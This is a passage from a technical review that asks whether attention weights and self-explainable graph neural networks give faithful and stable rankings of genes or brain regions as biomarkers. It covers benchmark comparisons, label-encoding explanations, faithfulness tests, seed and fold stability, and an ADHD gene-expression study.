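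Even a perfect result on this test would apply only to edges, not to gene measurements. Changing gene A's attention weight on gene B leaves B's expression the same, and that expression still reaches the output through B's other neighbours and its connection to itself. Biomarker researchers need to know what happens when B's expression changes. In a GAT, that change simultaneously alters B's value, its raw attention scores and the weights of every gene that shares a neighbourhood with it.

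### Comparing attention with a known answer

Another way to test a ranking is to build a dataset in which the right answer is known. Shin and colleagues used two such datasets. In BA-Shapes, small house-shaped groups of nodes are attached to a larger random graph, and the network predicts which part of a house, if any, each node belongs to. The expected explanation is the edges of the house. In Infection, a few nodes are infected, and the network predicts how far every other node is from the nearest infected one. The expected explanation is the path between the two nodes.

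The table gives the AUC for distinguishing the expected edges from the others in three-layer networks. Saliency is a plain gradient. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction, and FastDnX explains a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | Infection, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
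| Plain averaging | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Saliency | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.963 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.992 | 0.506 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

GATT was the only method near the top in all four columns, which is the best evidence here that attention weights can compete with other attribution methods. Plain averaging of the attention weights did respectably in three columns but no better than chance in the other, GATv2 on the Infection task. That failure is worrying because GATv2 was more accurate on this task than the GAT (99.9% against 92.7%).

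But the network may not have used the known answer. Chaszczewicz summarises the warnings in Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). If a network has to distinguish pattern A from pattern B, it can learn to detect only B and answer A by default. An explanation method that does not highlight A is then correct, but is marked wrong when compared with the known answer. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same objection and adds that random edges can recover the expected answer in some standard datasets.

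BA-Shapes seems to have a version of this problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, a square or a triangle from the house was enough for the network to predict correctly, so the network may not need the whole house. Shin and colleagues noticed that GATT emphasised the edges of the house nearest the target node. GATT could be describing the network correctly and scoring lower as a result. Infection is a better test because the network has to use the path to get the distance right, and Shin and colleagues scored only nodes with a single shortest path.

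Gradients are not a dependable standard either. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested gradient scores on eight graph-learning methods by removing the 10% of edges with the highest scores, and found a clear advantage over removing random edges in only a few. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) says the consensus is still that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions. Shin and colleagues' results suggest the narrower conclusion that averaging attention weights over layers is unreliable, but better calculations work in some architectures.

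### When every node can attend to every other

In some newer models, called graph transformers, every node can attend to every other node, not only to its neighbours. A single softmax then divides each node's attention among all the nodes, as it did among the words in the text classifiers of 2019. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied where the attention goes in such models in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*. They averaged the attention weights over heads, multiplied the resulting matrices over layers, and called the product an Attention Graph.

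They then kept only the strongest connections in each Attention Graph and compared them with the edges of the original graph. In models with unrestricted attention, the F1 score was below 4% on all seven datasets. A version that favoured nearby nodes scored between 28% and 86%, but it had been given the distances between nodes. If a transformer can attend across all genes, its strongest attention weights may therefore not match known interactions.

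The unrestricted models also developed "reference nodes", which receive high attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the model classifies each node by comparing it with these references. In a gene network, reference nodes would rank highest by attention received. They might be essential to the calculation, or they might contribute little despite the attention they receive, like the first word of a text in a language model. El and colleagues did not remove any nodes to test this.

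On some datasets the two kinds of transformer were about equally accurate, though one mostly attended to each node's own features and the other to reference nodes. If the nodes had been genes, the two models would have produced different candidate biomarkers.

A network may also have almost no preferences to rank. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) checked this in a GATv2 that predicted demand on 500 electricity feeders, each with about ten neighbours. It used the entropy of the attention weights, divided by its maximum:

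$$H_i = \frac{-\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\log \alpha_{ij}}{\log d_i}$$

This ratio is 1 if a node weights all its neighbours equally and 0 if it attends to only one. It averaged about 0.99 in each of three training runs. When attention is this even, sorting edges by attention weight mostly sorts them by the degree of the receiving node. A node can still favour one neighbour when the ratio is high. For example, if one of ten neighbours gets twice the weight of each of the others, the ratio is 0.987. But the ratio takes one line of code to compute, and a study that ranks genes by attention could report it with the ranking.

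## Can a faithfulness test pass an explanation that is false?

A self-explainable graph network selects its explanation before it makes a prediction. An extractor *e* gives every node or edge a score between 0 and 1 and selects those with high scores. A classifier *g* then makes the prediction from the selection, so the prediction for a graph *G* is *g*(*e*(*G*)). This design does not guarantee faithfulness, even though the classifier receives only the selection, because the extractor processes the whole graph and can encode the answer in its choice of nodes or edges.

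*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already found limitations in several self-explainable GNNs and in the measures researchers used to assess their faithfulness.

### How GSAT selects edges

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced GSAT partly because ordinary attention had done poorly as an explanation. A GAT learns several weights for every edge, and they thought combining them was far from trivial. GSAT learns one score *p* per edge. A small neural network computes it from the representations of the two nodes, and a sigmoid function puts it between 0 and 1. GSAT applies the sigmoid to each edge separately, so unlike in a GAT, the scores around a node do not have to add up to 1, and all of a gene's edges can score near 1, or none of them.

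During training, GSAT keeps each edge with probability *p* and otherwise drops it, drawing again on every pass. Each edge also adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The researcher sets *r*, usually to 0.7. The penalty is then 0 for an edge with a score of 0.7 and 0.36 for one with a score of 1. Raising a score to 1 is therefore worthwhile only if including that edge every time improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The other edges' scores stay near 0.7, so the classifier still receives those edges about 70% of the time. To explain a prediction, researchers rank the edges by *p*.

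GSAT did well in tests where the correct explanation was known. Its scores had an AUC of 0.996 for identifying the chemical groups thought to make certain molecules cause mutations, compared with 0.910 for the best of five other methods. Removing the random dropping made the explanations much worse, which Miao and colleagues took as a sign that a GAT's fixed weights may not be good explanations either.

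### A code hidden in the selection

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, built a simple dataset to show what can go wrong. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether it has more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains exactly one green node and one violet node, which provide no information about the answer because every graph has them.

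Suppose a network must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and the graph has three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node if there are not. The classifier only needs to learn that green means "no" and violet means "yes". The network is right every time, but its explanation for this graph is the green node, which is irrelevant to whether there are more blue nodes than red ones.

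Azzolin and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever every graph contains such a node for each possible answer. A network can then reach the lowest possible loss while highlighting only those nodes. The theorem covers GSAT and four other designs, and assumes that the extractor gives only extreme scores. It shows that such a solution exists but doesn't establish how often training finds it.

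The penalty meant to keep explanations concise favours the code. For the colour task, Azzolin and colleagues set *r* to 0.3 and scored nodes instead of edges, so each node with a score of 1 adds 1.20 to the penalty. The total is 1.20 for selecting the green node and 3.61 for selecting the three red nodes, which would be enough to establish the answer.

Miao and colleagues proved that if one pattern in the graph determines the label, selecting that pattern is an optimal solution for GSAT's objective. A selection that merely encodes the label can score just as well, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the pattern need not be the only optimal solution.

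The code is also arbitrary. Swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier gives a second network with the same predictions and the opposite explanations.

Gene networks such as Ali's meet part of the theorem's condition, because every participant has the same 300 genes. A selector could in principle mark gene A in everyone it classifies as ill and gene B in everyone else. Comparing the two groups' scores would then show a very large difference for both genes, even if neither gene's expression were related to the disease. The networks don't fully meet the condition, because expression differs from person to person, while the green node is always identical.

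### How the usual tests miss it

Most faithfulness tests measure either sufficiency or necessity. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if changing the explanation changes the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) scores explanations by the harmonic mean of the two and proves that in some tasks the smallest part of a graph that preserves the prediction can score zero.

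Several sufficiency tests fail on the green node for simple reasons:

- Deleting everything else leaves no red and no blue nodes. Blue is still not in the majority, so the prediction does not change.
- Deleting edges has no effect because the task only involves counting nodes.
- Replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph that has the same label brings in another graph without a blue majority.

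Necessity tests also fail to reveal why the extractor chose the green node. If a researcher removes the node, the classifier no longer receives its code and becomes uncertain, so the test correctly shows that the classifier needs the node. The edge-masking tests in the previous section would have a similar problem if a researcher applied them only to the classifier.

To measure how often this happens, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to highlight irrelevant nodes while still predicting accurately. They tried up to 50 changes to each graph and counted an explanation as rejected if any change exposed it as false. Besides the colour task, they used sentences labelled by sentiment, molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations (MUTAG), and handwritten digits converted to graphs (MNISTsp). The table gives the percentage of these false explanations that each test rejected (higher is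 better), as a range over three kinds of network.

| Test | Colours | Sentences | MUTAG | MNISTsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything outside the explanation | 12–32 | 8–51 | 21–70 | 65–93 |
| Delete edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 4–14 | 70–75 | 99 |
| Swap the rest with another graph's | 0–3 | 7–14 | 99 | 99 |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27 | 9–44 | 4–5 | 38–58 |
| Extension sufficiency test | 48–49 | 49–62 | 94–97 | 100 |

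How well a test detects false explanations can depend heavily on the dataset. Swapping caught 99% of the false explanations on MUTAG but at most 3% on the colour task. In a medical study, a good faithfulness score from a single test may therefore be very weak evidence that an explanation is true, unless the study also shows that the test can detect false explanations in data of that kind.

### The extension sufficiency test

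The last row of the table is Azzolin and colleagues' own test. It keeps the explanation *R*, deletes random combinations of the other nodes and edges, and runs the whole network again, including the extractor. Its score is the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here *G′* is any graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph, and *d* measures the difference between two predictions. In the example with three red and two blue nodes, deleting two red nodes leaves blue in the majority. The extractor switches to violet, so the prediction changes and the test rejects the green node as an explanation.

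The test still missed about half of the false explanations on the colour task. One likely reason is that it keeps each remaining node with a probability of one half. A graph with 60 red and 20 blue nodes will almost always still have more red nodes after these deletions, so 50 attempts are unlikely to expose the code. Some combination of deletions would expose it, but there are far too many to try them all. With more attempts per graph, the test's rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the other tests levelled off at about 17% or did not improve.

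A test that rejected every explanation would also score 100% in the table, so Azzolin and colleagues checked whether the tests accept explanations that should pass. They trained networks on the colour and digit tasks to select everything needed for the answer, such as all the red nodes when red was in the majority. The extension sufficiency test rejected only 1–7% of these explanations. The swapping test rejected 35–93%, which suggests that its 99% score on MNISTsp came largely from rejecting almost any explanation.

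A faithfulness test can still reject a good explanation, since a prediction may change only because the reduced graph is unfamiliar to the model, as with Amara and colleagues' toxic fragments. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider trusting a false explanation worse than rejecting a good one.

The test also cannot detect whether an explanation includes parts of the graph that the network does not use. As long as the explanation includes everything the network does use, deleting anything outside it leaves the prediction unchanged. An explanation that consists of the whole graph therefore always passes.

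### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the networks normally, with settings that encouraged small explanations, and got mixed results. In the table, SMGNN is a network that penalises the total size of the selection. The last column describes the runs they examined in detail.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the network selected |
|---|---|---|---|
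| GSAT, colours | 100% | 59% | Usually one red or one blue node |
| SMGNN, colours | 99% | 87% | Green and violet for one answer, nothing for the other |
| GSAT, MNISTsp | 95% | 2% | The digit and some background |
| SMGNN, MNISTsp | 87% | 99.5% | Background |
| GSAT, MUTAG | 81% | 64.5% | Single atoms, often carbon or nitrogen |
| GSAT, sentences | 84% | 0% | The whole sentence |

GSAT's explanations on the colour task leave out many nodes that the network must have used, since a single red node cannot show that red is in the majority. They still look more reasonable than a green node, because the answer depends on red and blue. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues examined, deleting everything outside the explanation rejected only 0.9% of these explanations, while the extension sufficiency test rejected 58.7%. A short list of genes could mislead in the same way if each gene is relevant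 but the prediction depends on hundreds of others.

The MUTAG result is surprising because GSAT reached an AUC of 0.996 in Miao and colleagues' tests on mutagenic molecules. However, the two studies used different settings and measured different things. The AUC shows whether the expected chemical groups rank above the rest of the molecule. Sufficiency tests whether the part above a cut-off contains everything the network uses, so a ranking can have a high AUC and still do badly on it.

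GSAT's 0% on sentences is only technically a success, because it gave nearly every word a score close to 1. Its 2% on MNISTsp is a real success and shows that this kind of network can select the relevant part of a graph without special supervision. Researchers cannot yet predict which outcome they will get.

Adjusting the size penalty does not solve the problem. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) traces inconsistent explanations to penalties too weak to remove redundant edges from the selection. Penalties can also be too strong. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) increased the penalty in SMGNN on a synthetic task, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. The scores of the edges that mattered also became less stable when the network ran again on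 its own explanation.

*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes training networks to give the same explanation on that second run. This may remove some noise, but it would not rule out a code. In the colour example, the extractor finds no blue majority when given only the green node, so it selects green again.

### Selectors in brain research

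Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrainIB++*, used a selector to look for biomarkers of schizophrenia in functional MRI scans. Their main dataset has more than 1,100 people. Each brain graph has the same 105 nodes. Each node is a network of brain areas whose signals vary together, and its features are its correlations with the other nodes. The selector gives each node a probability of being selected. Hu and colleagues averaged these probabilities over participants and matched the 20 nodes with the highest averages to named brain regions.

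Nobody has shown that BrainIB++ uses a hidden code. Its loss differs from that of the networks in the theorem, and its node features differ between people and may carry real information about the illness, which makes a code less necessary. But all participants share the same nodes, and the extractor processes the whole brain graph before it selects any of them, so a code is possible and a study of this kind has to test for one.

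Hu and colleagues support their ranking with earlier research on schizophrenia, a comparison with a simpler model, and statistical tests of the selected regions. They highlight five regions that ranked high in both the main dataset and a second one from UCLA. In the main dataset, they compared patients with controls on three measures of how well connected each region is. Two of the five regions, the right fusiform and the right postcentral gyrus, differed significantly on at least one measure before correction for multiple tests. The other three showed no significant difference on any measure. This would be expected if the selection were partly a code, but also if the network used connection patterns that the three measures miss.

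The top-20 lists for the two datasets overlapped by 40%, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence of robust biomarkers. However, both lists came from the same trained selector, so a code it had learned would also carry over from one dataset to the other. The network was 70.9% accurate on the UCLA data, where about 69% of people were healthy, so calling everyone healthy would have been almost as accurate.

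Researchers could add the extension sufficiency test by keeping the selected regions, deleting random sets of the others, rerunning the extractor and classifier, and recording how often the predicted diagnosis changes. They could also prevent the choice of regions from encoding the diagnosis by training a new classifier on the same 20 regions for every participant. In the colour task, a classifier that always received the green and violet nodes would do no better than guessing. If a classifier restricted to the 20 brain regions still predicted well in new patients, measurements from those regions would have to contain information about the diagnosis, although the original network might have used something else.

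## Do attention rankings survive a new seed, a new split or a changed graph?

A trained GAT produces one ranking of genes or brain regions. A different random seed, a different patient split or a slightly different graph might have produced another. If the top of the ranking changes each time, a second laboratory has little reason to measure the genes listed there. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis, but what they learn depends on whether they change the seed, the split or the graph.

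### What can change between two rankings

The random seed sets the starting values of *W* and *a*, the order in which the network processes participants, and any random dropping of features during training. Two seeds can therefore produce networks that predict equally well but have different attention weights. Single heads are also hard to compare between runs because training does not tie a head to any particular role. Head 1 in one run may resemble head 2 in the next, or no head at all, so researchers who rank genes by one head's weights would have to match the heads between runs before comparing rankings.

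A new split changes which participants the network learns from, and it may also change the graph, as it did in Ali's gene network. If two genes have a correlation of 0.6 among 76 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.73. Because of this sampling error, many pairs near Ali's threshold of 0.6 will gain or lose an edge when the participants change. Each gained or lost edge alters the softmax of both genes.

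Researchers also change the graph when they choose brain regions and connection thresholds. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that there are many ways to make these choices, and that testing them to see which best predicts the diagnosis inflates a model's apparent performance. The same choices affect the attention ranking. For example, a small region cannot be ranked separately if the atlas merges it with its neighbour.

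A new cohort changes the people, the scanner or laboratory, and often how doctors made the diagnosis. A new cohort is also the most relevant test for a biomarker, which has to work in patients the original researchers never saw.

Changing several things at once tests overall stability but does not show which change caused any disagreement. *Interpretable AI for relating brain structural and functional connectomes* (2022) retrained a model on 100 different data splits, each with a new random start, and found the same subnetwork of connections every time. The result is strong, but the model predicted brain activity patterns rather than a disease, and its scores were based on how often an algorithm selected each connection, not on attention weights.

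### How much agreement would chance produce?

The simplest measure is top-*k* overlap, the fraction of one list of *k* items that also appears in the other. For lists of equal length, this is the same as the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the number of shared items by the combined length of the lists. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. It is lower than the Dice coefficient unless the lists are identical or share nothing. If two lists of 20 share 15 items, the Dice coefficient is 30/40, or 0.75, and the Jaccard index is 15/25, or 0.60.

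All these measures need a chance level. If two lists of *k* items come at random from the same *n* candidates, each item on the first list has a probability of *k*/*n* of being on the second, so the expected number of shared items is

$$E[\text{shared}] = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

| Lists compared | Shared by chance | Dice | Jaccard (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 of 300 genes | 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
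| Top 20 of 160 brain regions | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Top 20 of 116 brain regions | 3.4 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Top 30 of 116 brain regions | 7.8 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Top half of any set | Half the list | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A Dice coefficient of 0.26 would be well above chance for the top 20 of 300 genes, but no better than chance for the top 30 of 116 regions.

Kendall's W measures how well several complete rankings agree. It adds up each item's ranks over all the runs and compares the spread of these totals with the largest spread possible. For *m* runs and *n* items without ties,

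$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the total of item *i*'s ranks and the bar marks the average total. W is 1 if every run gives the same order, but random rankings give an average of 1/*m*, not 0. With five runs the chance level is 0.20, and with 30 it is 0.03.

Suppose three runs put genes A, B and C in the orders ABC, ACB and BAC. The rank totals are 4, 6 and 8, which gives a Kendall's W of 0.44. This is weaker agreement than it may look, because random orders would give 0.33 on average, and the average Spearman correlation between two of the runs is only 0.17. Readers can calculate that correlation from any published W as (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of runs.

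### Why agreement between folds overstates replication

Many studies measure stability by comparing the rankings from different folds of cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, each network trains on four fifths of the participants. Any two networks have three of those four fifths in common, so they share 75% of their training data. With *K* folds the shared fraction is

$$\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

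which comes to 89% for ten folds. Using more folds therefore tends to make the rankings look more stable, even though the researcher has recruited nobody new.

Chance features of the sample can also make rankings agree across folds. If a few patients in a small study have unusually high expression of one gene, each fold's training data will include most of them, and the gene may rank high every time. Splitting the participants into two halves and training a network on each would be a stricter test. But each network would learn from fewer people, so some of the disagreement between the two rankings would come from the smaller samples.

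### Training a network to keep its attention stable

In Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, the aim was to make attention less sensitive to small changes.

 Their method, FGAI, replaces a trained network's attention weights with new ones that should meet four conditions:

- The neighbours with the highest weights are mostly the same as in the original network.
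- Those top neighbours stay mostly the same when the weights change slightly.
- The predictions stay close to the original network's.
- The predictions also change little when the weights change slightly.

Conditions on the ranking alone would not be enough, because two sets of weights can rank neighbours identically and still lead to very different predictions. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put three neighbours in the same order as weights of 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049.

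Training minimises the difference between the new and original predictions, with a penalty for breaking each of the other three conditions. At every step, an inner search looks for the small change to the weights that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the weights to withstand it. Top-*k* overlap is a count and has no useful gradient, so FGAI instead penalises differences between the weights of the top-ranked items.

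To test the method, the team added 20 new nodes to each graph, connected them at random, and optimised their features to disrupt the network. The table compares F1 scores before and after this attack. The last column gives the change in the plain GAT's attention weights divided by the change in FGAI's.

| Dataset | GAT before | GAT after | FGAI before | FGAI after | Attention change, GAT ÷ FGAI |
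|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 4.8 |
| Amazon-CS | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 4.2 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.8 |
| Arxiv | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.1 |

FGAI's predictions stayed almost unchanged on all five datasets, and its attention changed much less than the plain GAT's on four of them. On Arxiv, the GAT's attention changed only about 10% more than FGAI's, but the GAT's predictions changed drastically, so stable attention does not guarantee stable predictions.

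Attention can also change when accuracy does not. One graph transformer, trained on Amazon-CS with a standard defence against attacks, had an F1 of 0.37 before and after the graph was changed, yet its attention changed about ten times as much as that of an undefended transformer. Deleting edges had almost no effect on the defended model's predictions, so it had probably learned to give nearly every node the same label. Steady accuracy therefore doesn't show that an attention ranking is steady, and studies need to measure the two separately.

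The team also deleted up to half of the edges in order of attention. On the original Amazon-Photo graph, deleting the most-attended edges first harmed the plain GAT's predictions much more than deleting the least-attended first, as it should if attention reflects importance. After the attack, deleting the least-attended edges improved the predictions. FGAI's attention passed the test on both the original and the attacked graph.

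These results provide little evidence about whether a list of 20 genes would recur. FGAI's top *k* covers about half of all the edges in a graph, and two random halves would overlap by about 50% by chance. The top 20 could change completely while the top half stayed nearly the same. It is also unclear how much the two conditions on the ranking contribute. When Hu, Huang and colleagues removed both from a GAT's training on Amazon-Photo, the attack changed attention by almost the same amount as before.

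FGAI also starts from one trained network and preserves most of its attention ranking. A different seed would produce a different starting network, and FGAI would preserve that network's ranking instead. The experiments used five seeds, but the stability scores compare attention before and after an attack, not between seeds. None of the datasets contains patients, and measurement error in a blood sample is unlikely to resemble features that an algorithm has optimised to disrupt the network.

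### What brain studies found

*Learning Multi-Scale Hypergraph for High-Order Brain Connectivity Analysis* (Sim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of brain regions from up to 30 seeds. Its model, MuHL, uses hyperedges, which can each join any number of nodes. MuHL learns how strongly each region belongs to each hyperedge and ranks regions by the sum of these strengths. It also computes attention weights between regions, but the ranking does not use them.

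The tests used data from 650 people in ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease, and 181 in PPMI, a study of Parkinson's disease. Over 30 runs, Kendall's W was 0.82 on ADNI and 0.71 on PPMI, both far above chance. These values correspond to average Spearman correlations of about 0.81 and 0.70.

ADNI may have done better because of the gap in scores after its top four regions. Those four scored between 0.94 and 1, and the fifth scored only 0.55, so a small change in scores would not move a region into or out of the top four. On PPMI, by contrast, the first ten regions all scored between 0.83 and 1. Even on ADNI, the sixth, seventh and eighth regions scored 0.532, 0.529 and 0.528, so their order means very little.

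In *Information bottleneck-guided heterogeneous graph Learning for interpretable neurodevelopmental Disorder diagnosis*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared folds instead of seeds. They trained a model to detect autism on brain scans from 871 people, and ADHD on scans from 582. This model also contains attention layers, but its ranking comes from a later layer that compresses the brain graph to the information most useful for diagnosis. Each region's score is its normalised mutual information, a measure of how much information two quantities share.

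The table converts both studies' results to the same units:

| Study and data | What changed | List | Shared items | Shared by chance | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim and colleagues, ADNI | 30 seeds | Top 20 of 160 | About 18 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| Sim and colleagues, PPMI | 30 seeds | Top 20 of 116 | About 17 | 3.4 | 0.74 |
| Li and colleagues, autism | 10 folds | Top 30 of 116 | About 22 | 7.8 | 0.58 |
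| Li and colleagues, ADHD | 10 folds | Top 30 of 116 | About 21 | 7.8 | 0.55 |

Li and colleagues reported Dice coefficients of 0.73 for autism and 0.71 for ADHD, which look closer to the MuHL results than the Jaccard values do. They trained on 80% of participants in each fold, so any two networks shared at least 75% of their training data, and they used the same seed throughout. Their figures therefore don't include the variation that Sim and colleagues measured.

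These are good results for learned scores, but neither study tested a ranking of attention weights. The near-infrared study of Alzheimer's disease did, and its lists overlapped far less between folds (a Jaccard index of 0.104). This low overlap does not prove that attention is less stable than other scores, because the study was small and ranked connections, which are far more numerous than regions. A fair comparison would compute several kinds of score from the same trained networks.

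Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that a model will work in a new cohort. MuHL was 93.2% accurate in ordinary cross-validation on ADNI, but accuracy fell to 56.0% when Sim and colleagues trained it on one phase of ADNI and tested it on the others. Having less training data may explain part of the drop. These tests measured prediction accuracy, so the regions might still rank similarly in the other phases, but agreement between seeds can't show whether they do.

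### Can a network's confidence warn of an unreliable ranking?

Published rankings rarely indicate which positions are stable. Chan and colleagues found that almost none of the attribution methods they discussed give uncertainty estimates. A network does give a probability with each diagnosis, and researchers might hope that high probabilities at least indicate a dependable model.

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (Pakravan, 2026) tested how far to trust those probabilities, using brain scans from 74 people with cocaine use disorder and 64 without. A GAT classified them with 80.0% accuracy, but this figure is probably too high because the same participants were used both to choose when to stop training and to measure accuracy.

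The network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 12.7 percentage points on average. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence were right about 87.5% of the time, and most of the network's mistakes had a confidence of around 92–95%.

Pakravan also estimated the model's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the trained network many times (200 here) while randomly switching off parts of it. Greater variation in the outputs means greater uncertainty. The outputs varied little for both correct and incorrect diagnoses, so this measure was little help in identifying errors.

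The study tested only predictions, but researchers could use the same 200 runs to record how far each region moves up or down the attention ranking. The study's results are a reason for caution, however. All 200 runs come from one trained network, so the ranking could be stable across them and still change with another seed. Retraining with different seeds takes more computing time but tests this directly.

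Pakravan also points out that a region's degree depends on the atlas, and that networks usually treat the atlas as if it were certain. This matters especially here because each region started with only two features, its degree and the average degree of its neighbours. In the first layer of an original GAT, the part of the raw attention score that ranks the neighbours is then

$$s_j = c_1 d_j + c_2 m_j$$

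where *d<sub>j</sub>* is region *j*'s degree, *m<sub>j</sub>* is its neighbours' average degree, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are learned numbers. A first-layer head can therefore rank regions only by some combination of the two.

### How a stable ranking can be wrong

A ranking that depends only on the edges, such as the one that equal attention produces, would be perfectly stable on a fixed graph. Every seed and fold would produce the same list, with a Jaccard index and a Kendall's W of 1, even if the model were trained on shuffled diagnoses.

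Real attention weights are not equal, but degree can still account for most of the agreement between runs. Suppose each gene's score is the sum of a fixed part, set by its degree, and a random part that changes with the seed. If the fixed part has a variance of 4 across genes and the random part has a variance of 1, the correlation between two runs is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. MuHL's runs on ADNI agree about this closely, but the scores in this example don't depend on the disease.

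MuHL's ranking may not work this way, but Sim and colleagues attribute its stability partly to a step that smooths each region's features over the brain graph, so the graph's structure shapes the result. They rule out random starting values as the source of the ranking, but that doesn't show the disease is the source. They also warn against interpreting the regions as causal biomarkers.

Shuffling the diagnoses can help separate the two explanations. If networks trained on shuffled diagnoses agree with one another as well as networks trained on the real ones, and rank the same genes highest, the agreement comes from the graph or the measurements. A researcher could also remove the part of each score that degree predicts and check whether the remainder still agrees between runs.

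Low agreement can also mislead. Suppose a disease affects 20 groups of five genes, and the genes in each group carry nearly the same information. If two networks each pick one gene at random from every group, their lists will share only four genes on average, a Jaccard index of about 0.11, even though both networks found all 20 groups. Comparing groups of co-expressed genes instead of single genes would reveal the agreement, as long as the researcher defines the groups before looking at the rankings.

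## What happened when attention rankings were tested on patient data?

Few studies have compared attention rankings with other measures of importance in patient data. Ali's ADHD study did so in detail and found that the genes with the most attention tended to be the least important by the other measures. However, the network could barely detect ADHD, which limits what any gene ranking from it could show.

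### Keeping test participants out of training

The 76 participants include 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has ADHD. The other 44 people are unrelated. Ali used five-fold cross-validation, with about 15 people in each test fold.

Leakage occurs when information from the test participants reaches the model or the choice of features. Identical twins have similar gene expression, so a network trained on one twin might recognise the other. That would distort the measured performance, probably lowering it because the twins in this dataset have opposite diagnoses. Ali therefore kept both twins in the same fold. Ali also averaged each person's samples, of which there were about two, so that nobody could appear in both training and testing.

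Within each fold, Ali used only the training participants to choose the 300 most variable genes, scale their expression values and decide which correlated genes to connect.

The one remaining leak was in model selection. Ali trained each network for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data, kept the version with the highest AUC on the test fold, and reported that AUC. With only 15 people in a fold, the best of 150 versions can score well by luck. Ali lists this first among the study's limitations.

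### Could the network detect ADHD?

On the first division into folds, the GAT had an average AUC of 0.67, the GCN 0.57, and five conventional methods between 0.37 and 0.53. The gap between the two graph networks shrank when Ali repeated the comparison with 20 new divisions. The GAT averaged 0.624 and the GCN 0.599, and the GAT did better in 13 of the 20. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and Ali calls it fragile. The p-value is probably too low, because the test treats the 20 results as independent although they all come from the same 76 people.

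To find out how well the GAT would score by chance, Ali shuffled the diagnoses 150 times and retrained it each time with the same folds, genes, graph and number of epochs. Shuffling removed any real link between genes and diagnosis, yet the AUC averaged 0.613. It was probably so far above 0.5 because the best epoch was chosen on the test fold. Ten networks trained on the real diagnoses under the same conditions averaged 0.644. About a third of the shuffled runs did at least that well (p = 0.327).

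This also undermines the GAT's apparent lead over the conventional methods. The best of them, a support vector machine that scored 0.53, has no epochs to choose between, so its score did not get the same boost. A GAT that had learned nothing about ADHD could still have beaten it.

Ali also estimated how many participants a study would need to detect an effect of this size. The calculation converts the AUC into a standardised difference between the groups:

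$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

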